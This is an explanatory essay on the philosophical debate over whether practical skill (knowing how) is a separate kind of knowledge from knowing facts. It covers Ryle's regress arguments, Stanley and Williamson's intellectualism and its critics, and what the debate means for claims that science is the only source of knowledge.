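# Knowing How and Knowing That: Is Practical Skill a Kind of Knowledge That Science Cannot Supply?

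## Two kinds of knowledge and a claim about science

Knowing how to swim or ride a bicycle seems different from knowing that Turin is in Italy. Philosophers call the first knowing how, or know-how, and the second knowing that, or propositional knowledge. Since the 1940s they have argued over whether know-how is a separate kind of knowledge or only knowledge of facts held in a practical way. The argument matters outside the theory of knowledge because some people think that science is the only source of knowledge, and skill is an obvious possible exception.

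Anna has cycled to work for twenty years. When asked how she stays upright in a corner, she says something vague about leaning and keeping her balance, and if pressed for details she gets them wrong. Ben has studied mechanics. He can write down the forces on a moving bicycle and work out when it will tip over, but he has never ridden one, and when he tries he wobbles for a few metres and falls off. Each of them seems to know something the other does not.

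Neither case is far-fetched. The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price, in the lecture *Belief and Knowledge*, pointed out that even a beginner who has just learned to mount a bicycle is very unlikely to be able to describe the movements he makes. Ben resembles the aspiring golfer whom Ephraim Glick describes, in an example from an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. The golfer has absorbed the instructional books and videos but has never held a club.

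### Knowing a fact

Ben's kind of knowledge is easier to define. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. An English speaker who says "Snow is white" and a German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiß" use different sentences to express the same proposition. A proposition is true if things are as it describes them and false if they are not. Questions and commands such as "Shut the door" don't express propositions, because they are neither true nor false.

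To know that something is so, a person must at least believe it, and it must be true. Price called the second condition a platitude and illustrated it with the contradiction in "John knew that it was raining, but it wasn't". Even a firm belief can be false. There was presumably a time when everybody was absolutely sure that the earth is flat. A reasonable belief can also be false, since before they reached Australia, Europeans had plenty of evidence that all swans are white.

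True belief is still not enough for knowledge. In Price's example, a man believes that a horse will win because the race is on a Thursday, his lucky day. The horse wins, but the man did not know that it would, because he lacked a justification, which is roughly a good reason for his belief. So the traditional account defines "knowing that" as justified true belief.

Beliefs that are true by luck are a problem for this definition. In the chapter *Knowledge, Error, and Probable Opinion* of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell imagined a man who believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B, because he thinks the late Prime Minister was Mr. Balfour. It was in fact Sir Henry Campbell Bannerman, so the man's belief is true, but it rests on a mistake and is not knowledge. If he had an excellent reason for the mistake, such as a misprint in a reliable almanac,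 his true belief would be justified but would still seem not to be knowledge. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who published two such cases in 1963 as objections to the traditional definition. Most of them concluded that knowledge also requires the absence of this kind of luck, but they have never agreed on how to define that requirement.

Some philosophers doubt that knowledge can be defined. Seumas Miller (2022) reports in *Epistemic Actions, Abilities and Knowing-How* that Timothy Williamson takes knowledge to be a mental state of its own kind, which cannot be analysed into parts. Miller prefers to think of knowledge as a family of related notions, some more demanding than others. Philosophers also disagree about whether the knower must be able to cite the justification, or whether it is enough that a reliable process produced the belief. We can ask about skill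 without settling these disputes, using a working account of knowledge as justified belief that is true, and not by lucky accident.

### From craft to know-how

The ancient Greek distinction between *epistêmê*, usually translated as knowledge, and *technê*, craft or art, looks like an early but loose version of the one between knowing that and knowing how. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reserved *epistêmê*, in its strict sense, for what cannot be otherwise, and tied *technê* to making things under the guidance of true reason. Knowing that penicillin cures infections is not obviously a skill, but it is not *epistêmê* in this strict sense either, because it is hardly a necessary truth. Plato and the Stoics mixed *epistêmê* and *technê* more freely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, Plato's philosophers rule the city by a craft that rests on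 their knowledge of the forms, and the Stoics thought of virtue as a craft of life that rests on an understanding of the universe.

Gilbert Ryle introduced the modern distinction to analytic philosophy in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society in London in November 1945, printed in the Society's *Proceedings* for 1945–46. Ryle (1945) complained that philosophers concentrate on the discovery of truths, and that they either ignore the discovery of ways of doing things or try to reduce it to the discovery of facts. He returned to the subject in the second chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the book that made the distinction famous. He held that know-how is not a kind of knowing that. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, most philosophers accepted this for a long time, and psychologists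 applied the distinction to their own findings. The argument reopened in earnest in 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that know-how is a kind of knowing that.

Textbooks usually add knowledge by acquaintance, the knowledge we have of our friends, our pets or a toothache. Russell introduced the term, and in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, another chapter of the 1912 book, he said that we are acquainted with anything of which we are directly aware, without inference or any knowledge of truths. When he looked at his table, he was acquainted with its colour and apparent shape, but he knew the table itself only by description, as the physical object that causes those sensations. In everyday speech we are less strict, and say we know a table or a town. Acquaintance also differs from knowledge of truths in having no opposite. We can believe something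 false, but Russell noted that acquaintance cannot be erroneous, because we are either acquainted with a thing or we are not.

Russell contrasted knowledge of things with knowledge of truths, but he did not include know-how. The classicist M. F. Burnyeat, in *Episteme*, traced the list of three to Ryle's influence. Ryle used Russell's contrast in some writings and his own contrast between knowing how and knowing that in others, and from the 1950s onwards textbook writers combined the two. Burnyeat suspected that this three-part division was a product of its time and place. Plato's Greek has three prominent verbs for knowing, and none of them is used for only one of the three kinds.

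### Know-how, ability and habit

Know-how is knowledge of how to do something, and the dispute is about the kind that swimmers and chess masters have. The English phrase "knows how" covers more than skill. Glick mentions someone who has learned from others that he should jog three times a week to get in shape. In a sense he knows how to get in shape, but what he has is a piece of information. Burnyeat's example is "he knows how to find her", which usually just means that he knows where she is. Lars Hertzberg (2023) observes in *Acting automatically* that German does not merge the two senses so easily. Ryle's German translator could find no equivalent for the English pair "knowing how" and "knowing that", and settled for *Können* (being able) and *Wissen* (knowing).

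One sign that knowing how differs from ordinary knowledge of facts is that it has no counterpart in belief. Price noticed that people can believe that a bow tie goes a certain way, but nobody "believes how to" tie one. The nearest thing is having some idea how. A trainee pilot with some idea how to get an aircraft out of a spin might succeed three times in five and need the instructor's help the other two. He has part of the skill, whereas a false belief may be far from the truth.

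Philosophers have described cases of know-how without ability and of ability without know-how, although the two often seem to be the same. If you tell your employer at the pizza shop that you know how to ride a bicycle, and then fail to deliver a pizza because you can't ride one, your employer has a fair complaint. But Stanley and Williamson described a pianist who loses her arms and can no longer play, yet still seems to know how. David Carr described a novice trampolinist who performs a difficult somersault at the first attempt by pure luck. He was able to do it, since he did it, but he did not know how.

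Not everyone accepts these verdicts. Alva Noë replied that the injured expert keeps the ability but cannot use it. Hertzberg thinks the pianist case depends on an English idiom, since a German speaker would say that the pianist knows how one plays the piano but cannot play, which leaves no puzzle. Torin Alter doubts that the trampolinist lacks know-how. Still, the cases suggest a useful way to state the difference between ability and know-how, which Katherine Hawley and later Stanley developed. To credit people with either is to say that they would succeed if they tried, in some range of circumstances. For ability, the range normally stays close to actual circumstances, including the pianist's missing arms, while for know-how it can extend to circumstances in which she has her arms back. The trampolinist lacks know-how on this account because he would fail on most other attempts.

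Miller, by contrast, holds that know-how involves a technique or procedure that the person has learned. Most people can raise an arm, but there is no technique to it, so it may not be know-how. This view has the advantage of explaining why we call know-how a form of *knowledge*, a word that would add nothing if every ability counted.

Skill also differs from habit. Ryle distinguished drill from training. Drill produces automatic performances, such as a circus seal's tricks or a recruit's marching. When the same recruit is trained to shoot and read maps, he learns what counts as a mistake and how to correct it, and he can go on to teach himself. A skill can also be exercised in many more ways than a habit. One of Ryle's examples in *The Concept of Mind* was the clove hitch, a knot. Someone who knows how to tie it can also spot another person's clumsy attempt, work back from a bad knot to the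 slip that caused it, and imagine tying it properly.

Hertzberg objects that Ryle made the contrast too sharp, because people use "automatically" in two ways. They use it to explain a blunder, as when somebody drops his briefcase in the rubbish bin and carries the rubbish to work. They also use it to explain great skill, as when somebody negotiates London traffic while discussing Kant. The driver's automatic responses are part of his mastery, and Ryle himself conceded that skills contain habits. The contrast still holds in a more modest form, because a skilled person can usually notice and repair mistakes, and repetition alone does not give anybody that ability.

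### Three claims about science

People who say that our knowledge comes from science may have any of these in mind:

- All knowledge comes from science.
- All true factual claims come from science.
- Science is the best source of knowledge, or of true factual claims.

"Science" may mean the natural sciences alone, or any systematic empirical inquiry, including history and the social sciences. The claim that science cannot supply some kinds of knowledge has a different version for each meaning. The two versions are easy to confuse, and practical skill bears on each differently.

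To be worth discussing, the claim about facts must be read sympathetically, as saying that science is how we establish that propositions are true. Science does not make them true. Either it rained on a certain hill on a certain day ten thousand years ago or it did not, and probably no scientist will ever find out which.

Read that way, the claim is compatible with a good deal of knowledge from elsewhere, provided that it is not knowledge of facts. In *Knowing how to*, Jesús Navarro (2021) writes that know-how seems to relate people to types of action, while knowing that relates them to true propositions. If so, Anna's skill is no counterexample to the claim about facts, since what she learned on her bicycle is not a factual claim. But it might well be a counterexample to the claim that *all knowledge* comes from science, which a single exception would refute.

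If, however, know-how turns out to be knowledge of facts, then Anna knows some truth about how to ride, and she learned it on the road without any help from physics. Her skill would then challenge both claims. Someone defending them might answer that trial and error is itself a small piece of empirical inquiry, or that scientists could discover the same truth by their own methods. If her skill were a bare ability, it would threaten neither claim, just as a sunflower's ability to turn towards the light threatens neither.

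The claim that science is the *best* source of knowledge is harder to refute with an example. Hardly anyone learns to swim from fluid dynamics, which counts against the claim if "best" means best for every single thing a person might know, but counts for little if it means best on the whole. Also, if Anna's knowledge and Ben's differ in kind, it is not obvious that physics and practice can be ranked on one scale.

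Ryle held that a scientist is primarily someone who knows how to answer certain sorts of question, and only secondarily someone who has found out a lot of facts. If he was right, some of the know-how in dispute belongs to science itself, and laboratory work depends on know-how as much as cycling does.

So there are two questions. The first is what know-how is: knowledge of facts, another kind of knowledge, or an ability that only sounds like knowledge. The second is whether science can supply it, which could mean either describing a skill or giving someone the skill. A physiologist might one day describe completely and correctly what Anna's body does on a bicycle, but nobody would be able to ride just from reading the description. Someone who thinks know-how is knowledge of facts may say that the description leaves nothing out and that the reader only needs to take it in differently. Someone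 who thinks it is another kind of knowledge will say that the reader still lacks what Anna knows.

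## Ryle: skill is not knowledge of facts

Ryle thought that nobody could acquire a skill just by learning facts. If he was right, Ben could learn facts about bicycles for the rest of his life and still not know how to ride one. Ryle defended this mostly by attacking the opposite view.

### The intellectualist legend

In his 1945 address, Ryle described a doctrine that he thought might go back to Plato. It holds that people exercise intelligence only when they think, and specifically when they consider propositions, so a practical action counts as clever or prudent only because the right thoughts accompany and steer it. He called this the "intellectualist legend". On this view, whoever acts intelligently does two things, a bit of theory and then a bit of practice. In *The Concept of Mind*, he wrote that according to the legend a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook from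 it, and a chess player must run over the rules and tactical maxims before he can make a good move.

For Ryle, a word like "clever" describes how somebody does something, not a second, hidden performance in the head. The legend of a hidden performance is tempting because intelligent and unintelligent actions can look the same. A clown trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but he does it on purpose, after much rehearsal, and where the children can see him. Ryle replied that the audience admires the tumbling itself, as an exercise of skill. A camera could not record the skill separately because a skill is not an event at all, just as a tidy room need not contain an extra piece of furniture that makes it tidy.

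Ryle also pointed out that witty people usually can't state any rules for making jokes, and that people avoided fallacies long before Aristotle wrote down the rules of inference. A defender of the legend can answer that the thinking happens too fast for anyone to notice. Ryle knew this answer, so he needed to show that hidden thinking would not explain intelligent action even if it took place.

### A regress of contemplation

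Ryle begins by observing that people can think well or badly. Suppose a man reminds himself of a moral maxim and then swims out to save someone from drowning. If he sensibly chose that maxim over a recipe or a rule of logic, then according to the legend he must first have considered how to choose. He must have done that sensibly too, and so on without end, so he would never get into the water. Ryle compared this to a world in which nobody has any money, so nobody can get a loan.

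The man faces a similar problem once he has found his maxim. Maxims are general and can't cover every detail of a situation, so he also needs good sense to apply this one. A soldier does not become a shrewd general merely by endorsing Clausewitz's strategic principles. In the address, Ryle considered the suggestion that some go-between faculty connects the maxim to the action. But such a faculty would have to be part thought and part action, so something else would have to connect its two parts.

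So far this is an argument against a story about what happens when people act. To use it against the claim that know-how is a kind of knowing that, we need to make the premises explicit. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson did so in 2001, in order to refute the argument. As Carlotta Pavese reconstructs it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has three premises:

1. Whenever you do something, you use your knowledge of how to do it.
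2. Knowing how to do something is knowing some proposition.
3. To use your knowledge of a proposition, you must contemplate that proposition.

Suppose you tie a knot. By premise 1, you use your knowledge of how to tie it. By premise 2, this knowledge is knowledge of a proposition, and by premise 3, you have to contemplate that proposition. But contemplating is also something you do, so you have to use your knowledge of how to contemplate. That is knowledge of a second proposition, which you also have to contemplate, and so on. You would have to contemplate infinitely many propositions before you could tie the knot. Since people do tie knots, at least one premise is false, and anti-intellectualists say it is premise 2.

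Carl Ginet replied in 1975 that premise 3 is false. When he leaves a room, he acts on his knowledge that he can open the door by turning the knob and pushing it, but he does so automatically, without putting the proposition to himself in any form. Stanley and Williamson quote the example with approval in *Skill* because it suggests that people act automatically on ordinary knowledge of facts, as they do on know-how.

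They also objected to premise 1, which is plausible only for intentional actions. The clown uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who falls over does not. A driver who brakes at a red light acts on her knowledge that the light is red. Even if she contemplates this fact, she need not do so intentionally. In that case she needs no further know-how to contemplate it, and the regress stops.

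Alva Noë suggested in *Against Intellectualism* that the contemplation might be intentional but unconscious. Perhaps it sometimes is, but the regress requires people to contemplate intentionally every time they use what they know, and, as Yuri Cath has pointed out, it is hard to see why anyone should believe that they do.

Ginet's reply defeats this version of the argument, but it also concedes that the legend is false, since a man who opens a door without first reciting anything is a counterexample to it. Some scholars think that the legend was all Ryle meant to refute. *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ryle, includes the complaint that recent writers have misappropriated him and ignored most of his arguments about how we describe minds. Still, Ryle said he wanted to prove that "knowledge-how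 cannot be defined in terms of knowledge-that", and Ginet's example does not establish that.

### A regress of use

Ryle had met a reply rather like Ginet's, that a good chess player knows the tactical maxims "implicitly" even if he never formulates them. He called this a shuffle because it doesn't explain how somebody could know all the maxims and still play like a fool. Such a player doesn't know how to *use* the maxims. Hertzberg makes the same point about instructions. If instructions guide every skilled performance, then knowing how to apply them seems to require higher-order instructions, and so on.

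In *Regarding a Regress* (2013) Cath identified an argument of this kind, which he called the employment regress and considered the most basic and plausible form of the objection. It keeps the first two premises and replaces the third:

1. Whenever you do something, you use your knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is knowing some proposition.
3. Whenever you use your knowledge of a proposition, you also use your knowledge of how to use it, which is a separate piece of knowledge.

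When you tie the knot, you use your knowledge of a proposition about knots. By premise 3, you also use your knowledge of how to use that proposition. By premise 2, this is knowledge of a second proposition, so by premise 3 you need to know how to use that one, and so on. No step requires you to contemplate anything, so Ginet's door example no longer answers the argument.

Intellectualists reject the new premise, which is plausible only if using a piece of knowledge is a separate, intentional action. A driver who brakes at a red light performs no separate act of using her knowledge about the light, and her response may be more like a reflex. Robert Stalnaker, among others, rejects the assumption behind the premise, that knowledge of facts has no effect on what we do until we choose to use it.

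They also argue that the regress would apply to Ryle. If using a fact takes know-how, then using know-how should take further know-how. Anna would need to know how to use her knowledge of how to ride, and then how to use *that* knowledge, and so on. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, accused Ryle of a double standard. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Stanley's Great Error* (2012), he wrote that Ryle assumes people need a prior mental act to manifest knowledge of a fact, but not to manifest know-how.

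Brian Weatherson gives the Rylean answer in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016), following a similar one by Jeremy Fantl. Skills are dispositions, and nothing has to come between a disposition and its trigger. If a string is disposed to sound middle C when struck, and somebody strikes it, it sounds without any intermediate step that could start a regress. But an intellectualist can say the same about knowledge of facts. Perhaps knowing that the light is red consists partly in being disposed to brake. Weatherson accepts that such knowledge could stop the regress in theory.

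If both sides can appeal to dispositions, the regress argument does not decide between them, and Cath also concluded that it fails. The drawback for intellectualists is that they now describe knowledge of facts in much the same terms that Ryle used for skill.

### Stupid things we do without meaning to

The replies so far rely on the idea that people do not bring their knowledge to bear on purpose. But we often call people clever or stupid for things that they didn't do on purpose. Weatherson borrows an example from Angela Smith. Hardly anyone intends to forget a friend's birthday, but it can still be a blameworthy thing to do, and Weatherson thinks it is stupid too. This allows anti-intellectualists to set up the regress again without mentioning intentions:

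1. Whenever you do something intelligently, on purpose or not, you manifest your knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is knowing some proposition.
3. To do something intelligently, you must bring the right knowledge to bear, and you must do that intelligently too.

A chess player makes an intelligent move. By premises 1 and 2, she manifests knowledge of some proposition. By premise 3, she applies that knowledge intelligently, rather than thinking of something irrelevant. By premise 1, she therefore manifests further know-how, which is knowledge of a second proposition, and she must apply that intelligently too.

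Stanley denies premise 3. He holds that our minds call up relevant knowledge automatically, and that they may do this well or badly but not intelligently or stupidly. Weatherson thinks this misdescribes everyday cases. In his example, Billy asks Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but she has invited Jack, and parties rarely go well when he is there. Suzy pauses, recalls that Jack has gone to Ohio, and predicts a success. It was smart of her to think of Jack. It would have been silly to stop and consider the risk of an alien invasion, even if she had then dismissed it. I don't see how to describe these differences without words like "smart" and "silly", which Stanley's view requires us to treat as a loose way of talking.

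Ellen Fridland raises a different objection to Stanley in *Problems with Intellectualism* (2013). She argues that he either fails to stop the regress or stops it by appealing to knowledge that is not propositional, and that his project fails either way.

Pavese offers intellectualists a way to end the regress by distinguishing two senses of "manifest". In one sense, you manifest know-how when it guides what you do. In the other, you merely give evidence of it, as a tree's rings give evidence of its age. A driver who automatically checks her blind spot gives evidence that she knows how to drive, and since nobody gives evidence of this kind cleverly or stupidly, the regress ends there. This works, but it makes the connection between know-how and action rather weak. Most of us would say that she checks her blind spot *because* she knows how to drive.

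Weatherson thinks that ordinary cases refute another answer an intellectualist could give, that the intelligent person simply knows which considerations are relevant and this knowledge guides her directly. Weatherson finds the answer coherent but offers two counterexamples. Alice has spent a lot on video equipment that doesn't work. She knows that money already spent is no reason to keep the equipment, but she can't stop thinking about the money and takes far too long to decide. Bob knows that a certain transformation often helps with puzzles like the one in front of him, and he would say so at once if asked. But the transformation never occurs to him, and he doesn't solve the puzzle. Both know the relevant fact but lack the skill of attending to the right things at the right time.

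Weatherson's conclusion is narrower than Ryle's. He holds that intellectual skill is not identical to any knowledge of facts, but he allows that when we say someone "knows how" to do something, we may often be reporting their knowledge of facts. An intellectualist about know-how could accept this and treat skill as something other than know-how.

### The pupil who accepts every premise

Ryle adapted another regress from Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Suppose that a pupil accepts two premises:

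- If it is raining, the match is off.
- It is raining.

The pupil also understands the sentence "The match is off", but he does not see that it follows from the premises. His teacher therefore tells him that if both premises are true, then the match is off. The pupil accepts this as a third premise but still does not see that the match is off. The teacher can tell him that if all three are true, the match is off, but that only gives him a fourth premise.

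According to Ryle, the pupil has enough information but doesn't know how to infer another fact from it. A rule of inference is not an extra premise, and people show that they know it by reasoning well and catching fallacies, whether or not they can state it.

Stanley answers that such a pupil does not really understand the premises, because anyone who understands "if" is disposed to draw the conclusion. This answer depends on a controversial theory of meaning, which his co-author Williamson has criticised. Pavese mentions another possible answer, that the pupil knows the rule but does not represent it in a practical way. On either answer, grasping a truth properly includes being ready to draw inferences from it. So intellectualists agree with Ryle that the pupil needs something other than more premises, but disagree with him about whether it is part of knowing a fact.

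### What the stupid chess player lacks

Ryle also had a simpler argument, which does not involve a regress, that a clever chess player need not know any truths that a stupid one doesn't. Suppose the clever player tells his opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent could memorise them all, recite them on demand, and still play stupidly.

Ryle considered the objection that the stupid chess player doesn't "really" know the maxims he has been taught, and has only learned them by heart, as a schoolboy learns his multiplication tables. On this view, he might play well if he seriously considered the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle replied that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it. Even if it comes to him by luck, he may not see that it fits the position, or how to apply it.

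Conversely, a boy can learn chess by watching which moves people allow, without ever hearing the rules. Ryle pointed out that we say this boy knows how to play, but we don't say that of a boy who can recite the rules and can't make the moves. He also mentioned literary critics who stated admirable rules of style in terrible prose.

The example of the clever and the stupid player needs some care, because the stupid player does know how to play chess, at least in the sense that he can make legal moves and finish a game. He can't play *well*, but that may take judgement or quickness as well as know-how. Pavese's swimming example avoids this difficulty. Your instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells you that you could swim that way too. You believe her, so you know a true answer to the question of how you could swim, but you might still drown if someone threw you into the pool.

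Most intellectualists accept that you do not know how to swim. They usually reply that you know the right fact, but not under a practical mode of presentation, the action-guiding way in which a swimmer grasps it. The examples of the chess player and the swimmer therefore refute the view that know-how consists of truths that one person can simply tell another, but not the view that it consists of truths that people can grasp in the relevant way only by practising.

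### Skill comes in degrees

Ryle noticed that people can know *in part* how to do something, but cannot know a single fact in part. A boy who has learned only some of the English counties has partial knowledge of them, but he either knows that Sussex is an English county or he doesn't. An ordinary chess player, by contrast, knows how to play pretty well, a champion knows better, and even the champion has more to learn. Ryle also thought that we can ask at what moment somebody learned a truth, but that it makes no sense to ask at what moment somebody acquired a skill.

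Pavese replies that Ryle compared know-how with the wrong kind of knowledge of facts, and that we should compare it with knowing *who*, *where* or *when*. Suppose that Priya, Tom and Lena came to a party. Somebody who knows only that Tom came partly knows who came. Somebody who knows all three names knows a better answer than somebody who knows only that a few people from work were there. So knowing who came can be partial, and one person can know it better than another, although it seems to consist entirely in knowing facts. Similarly, a person might partly know how to make a soufflé because she knows some of the facts that answer "How could I make one?"

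This is a good reply to the point about language. Gradual improvement is harder to explain. A violinist who practises a scale for a month may end up playing the same notes with the same fingers, only better, and it isn't obvious what new part of the answer she has learned. Pavese suggests that she is mastering a *practical* answer, and that her mastery is gradual because grasping that answer requires certain abilities. If so, the intellectualist can allow for degrees of skill, but the abilities needed to grasp the answer explain the improvement. The argument from degrees then depends on whether there is a practical way of grasping a fact, as do the cases of the chess player and the swimmer.

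### What know-how is, if not knowledge of facts

For Ryle a skill is a disposition, or a complex of dispositions. Brittle glass would shatter if something struck it, though it may never shatter. Brittleness is a single-track disposition because it shows itself in nearly the same way every time, whereas know-how shows itself in indefinitely many ways. In Ryle's example, a soldier hits the bull's eye, and to find out whether it was luck we look at whether he can do it again when the wind rises or the target moves, whether his next shots creep closer after a miss, and what advice he gives his neighbour. No single performance proves that he knows how to shoot, but a modest number of different ones is usually enough to show it.

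This explains why we cannot find the skill by looking for one special event, but not which dispositions count as know-how. Katherine Hawley described a smoker who reliably annoys a man by tapping on her cigarette pack, though she believes it is the smoke that annoys him. She has a disposition to annoy him when she tries, but she doesn't seem to know how to do it.

Kieran Setiya handles such cases by holding that someone who knows how to do something is disposed to do it under the guidance of her intention to do it. The smoker intends to annoy the man, but that intention guides the smoking, not the tapping that annoys him. According to Pavese, both Setiya and Hawley hold that people know how to do something if and only if they have the ability to do it intentionally, and nearly everyone in the debate accepts at least that whoever does something intentionally knows how to do it.

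Ryle remarked that a well-regulated clock keeps good time, but we don't call it intelligent, because intelligent people not only meet standards but also apply them to their own performance. Löwenstein (2017) builds on this thought in *Know-how as Competence*. On his account, know-how is a complex ability to do well at an activity, guided by an understanding of what it takes to do well. It requires all three of ability, understanding and knowledge of facts about the activity. Löwenstein presents this as an interpretation of Ryle, but also as a middle position, since he thinks that intellectualists and their opponents each mistake one ingredient of know-how for the whole.

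Löwenstein treats understanding as a capacity to assess performances. A capacity is not a separate act that has to come first, so he does not return to the legend, even though understanding may seem to take the place of the maxims that the chef recites. The cook tastes the sauce and shows her understanding by adjusting the salt.

Stephen Hetherington goes further than any of them and reverses the intellectualist's claim. Ryle had already argued that knowing that depends on knowing how, because discovering a fact takes skill and because nobody fully possesses a fact without knowing how to use it. He imagined a man who once learned the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it from a list. When told how far Nettlebed, which is on the way, is from Henley, the man cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle thought we would say that the man no longer knows the distance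 to Henley.

Hetherington, in *How to know that knowledge-that is knowledge-how* (2006), holds that knowing a fact is a kind of know-how. On his view, to know that Turin is in Italy is to have an ability, which you might exercise by answering a question, correcting a map or choosing the right train. He agrees with the intellectualists that there is fundamentally one kind of knowledge, but he thinks it is know-how, while they think it is knowledge of facts. Williams (2008), in *Propositional knowledge and know-how*, discusses Hetherington's paper together with those of Ryle and of Stanley and Williamson, and concludes that know-how sometimes consists in propositional knowledge and sometimes does not.

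An obvious objection to Hetherington is that we use knowledge to *explain* abilities. A traveller can find the right platform because she knows that the Turin train leaves from platform 4. If knowing this were just being able to do such things, the explanation would seem empty. Ryle's account of dispositions suggests an answer. Saying that a glass broke because it was brittle is informative, since it implies that other blows would have broken it too. But we can also ask what makes glass brittle, and the answer is its structure. An intellectualist can likewise ask what makes the traveller able to do all these things, and answer that she knows a fact.

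## Intellectualism: skill as knowledge of a way to act

If Anna's skill on a bicycle is knowledge of a fact, there must be a fact that she knows and Ben doesn't. Stanley and Williamson proposed one in their 2001 paper. Anna knows that a certain way of riding a bicycle is a way for *her* to ride one. This fact has nothing to do with mechanics, and she may know it without being able to describe that way of riding.

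They arrived at this fact by studying the grammar of "knows how". Later defenders have relied more on arguments about what it takes to do something on purpose.

### "Knows how" and "knows where"

"Anna knows how to ride a bicycle" resembles "Anna knows where to go" and "Anna knows when to leave" in that a question word and an infinitive follow "knows". Linguists call phrases like "where to go" embedded questions. These phrases can't stand alone as questions, but they can follow verbs like "wonder" and "remember".

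On linguists' standard account of such sentences, a person who knows where the station is must also know some fact that answers the question "Where is the station?", perhaps that it is behind the cathedral. It would be strange if "knows where" and "knows when" worked like this and "knows how" didn't. So Anna knows a fact that answers the question of how to ride a bicycle.

Her answer need not be complete. To know who came to a party, you may need to know every guest, but to know where to get a drink late at night, you only need to know one bar that is still open. Similarly, Anna only needs to know one way to ride.

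The infinitive does not specify who rides. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Stanley's 2011 book illustrates both possibilities. "Karl knows how to apply for a passport" is about how anyone applies for one, whereas "Karl knows how to curl his tongue" is about how Karl can curl his own.

The infinitive can also express what somebody ought to do or what somebody could do. "John knows where to go for a drink" may mean that he knows which bars are worth visiting, or only where he could get a drink. So "Anna knows how to ride a bicycle" could mean that she knows how people ought to ride, how people could ride, how she ought to ride, or how she herself could ride. When we talk about her skill, we mean the last of these.

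Stanley and Williamson argue that Anna knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if, for some way *w* of riding a bicycle, she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride. Which ways count depends on context.

This explains why Anna's poor answers about leaning and balance don't show that she lacks the knowledge. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson say that a tennis player may be able to express her knowledge of where to move her racket only with words like "here" and "this". The player still knows a fact, even though she couldn't write it in a manual.

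Stanley also replied to people who think that skilled action is too automatic to involve knowledge of facts. A baseball fielder catching a ball raises his glove automatically, and he does so because he knows *when* to raise it. If acting automatically on know-how shows that know-how isn't knowledge of facts, then knowing when to do something isn't knowledge of facts either.

The linguistic argument is hard to dismiss because its premises come from theories that linguists developed for reasons unrelated to skill. Glick opposes intellectualism in *Practical modes of presentation*, but he accepts that critics must either reject a premise or show that the conclusion doesn't follow. Those who reject a premise often point to languages that report skill without a question word.

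In *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions*, Habgood-Coote draws on a distinction of Glick's. He argues that grammar may show that know-how has to do with answers to a question, but it doesn't show how the person is related to those answers. She might have them stored as ordinary knowledge, or she might be able to work them out when she needs them. Stanley and Williamson's view requires her to have ordinary knowledge of them, which grammar alone doesn't establish.

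### The learner at the pool

Pavese's swimming example seems to be a counterexample to this analysis. An instructor points to a swimmer and truly tells a learner, "That is a way you could swim." The learner then knows, of a certain way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. According to the analysis, she therefore knows how to swim, but she might still drown if she fell into the pool.

Stanley and Williamson raised this problem themselves and answered it with practical modes of presentation. A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something, and the philosopher John Perry's story about a shopper shows why philosophers believe in them. The shopper knows that somebody with a leaking bag of sugar is making a mess of the supermarket, but he doesn't realise that he is the culprit. Once he realises, he stops and sees to the bag. He was thinking about the same person all along, but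 thinking of that person as himself made him act.

According to Stanley and Williamson, the swimmer and the learner differ in a similar way. Both think of the same way of swimming, but the learner thinks of it as what that person over there is doing, while the swimmer thinks of it practically and so is disposed to behave in certain ways. In his 2011 book, Stanley made the way of thinking part of the proposition, so on that version the swimmer and the learner know different propositions.

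Stephen Schiffer complained that Stanley and Williamson had not given readers "the slightest clue" what practical modes of presentation are like. Glick finds this a little unfair, but he thinks the comparison with the shopper fails. We naturally say that the shopper would stop if he thought of the culprit differently. But suppose that Joe can wiggle his ears and Fred can't. Someone reliable shows Fred a way of doing it and tells him that he could do it that way too. Fred still can't, and nobody would suggest that he only needs to think about ear-wiggling differently.

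Glick also asks what dispositions a practical mode of presentation involves. He imagines a woman in her eighties who used to do triple back flips on skis. She now uses a wheelchair, but her memory is perfect. A man of the same age has read everything about ski jumping but has never skied. Intellectualists usually say that people can keep their know-how when they lose the ability, like the pianist who lost her arms. They should therefore say that this woman still knows how to do the flips. But then she must now have some disposition that the man lacks, and Glick can't see what it could be.

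An intellectualist could answer that she would land the flip if she got her young body back, and the man would not. This difference is real, but it is about what they would be able to do in other circumstances, and Ryle could have described it without mentioning any fact she knows.

John Koethe objects that practical modes of presentation already involve know-how. Suppose a man knows, under a practical mode of presentation, that a certain way of swimming is a way for him to swim, but doesn't know how to swim in that way. He might then be unable to swim although nothing is stopping him. Stanley and Williamson would presumably not want to say that he knows how to swim. So grasping a fact about a way of acting practically must include knowing how to act in that way, which is the kind of knowledge they set out to explain.

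One possible reply is that something can be a kind of knowledge of facts even if we can't define it in terms of such knowledge. Stanley and Williamson noted that every assassination is a killing, although there may be no way to define "assassination" as killing plus something else. Glick answers that someone who regrets leaving a party early must believe that they left early, but regret isn't a kind of belief. Likewise, knowing how to swim might always come with knowledge of a fact without *being* knowledge of that fact.

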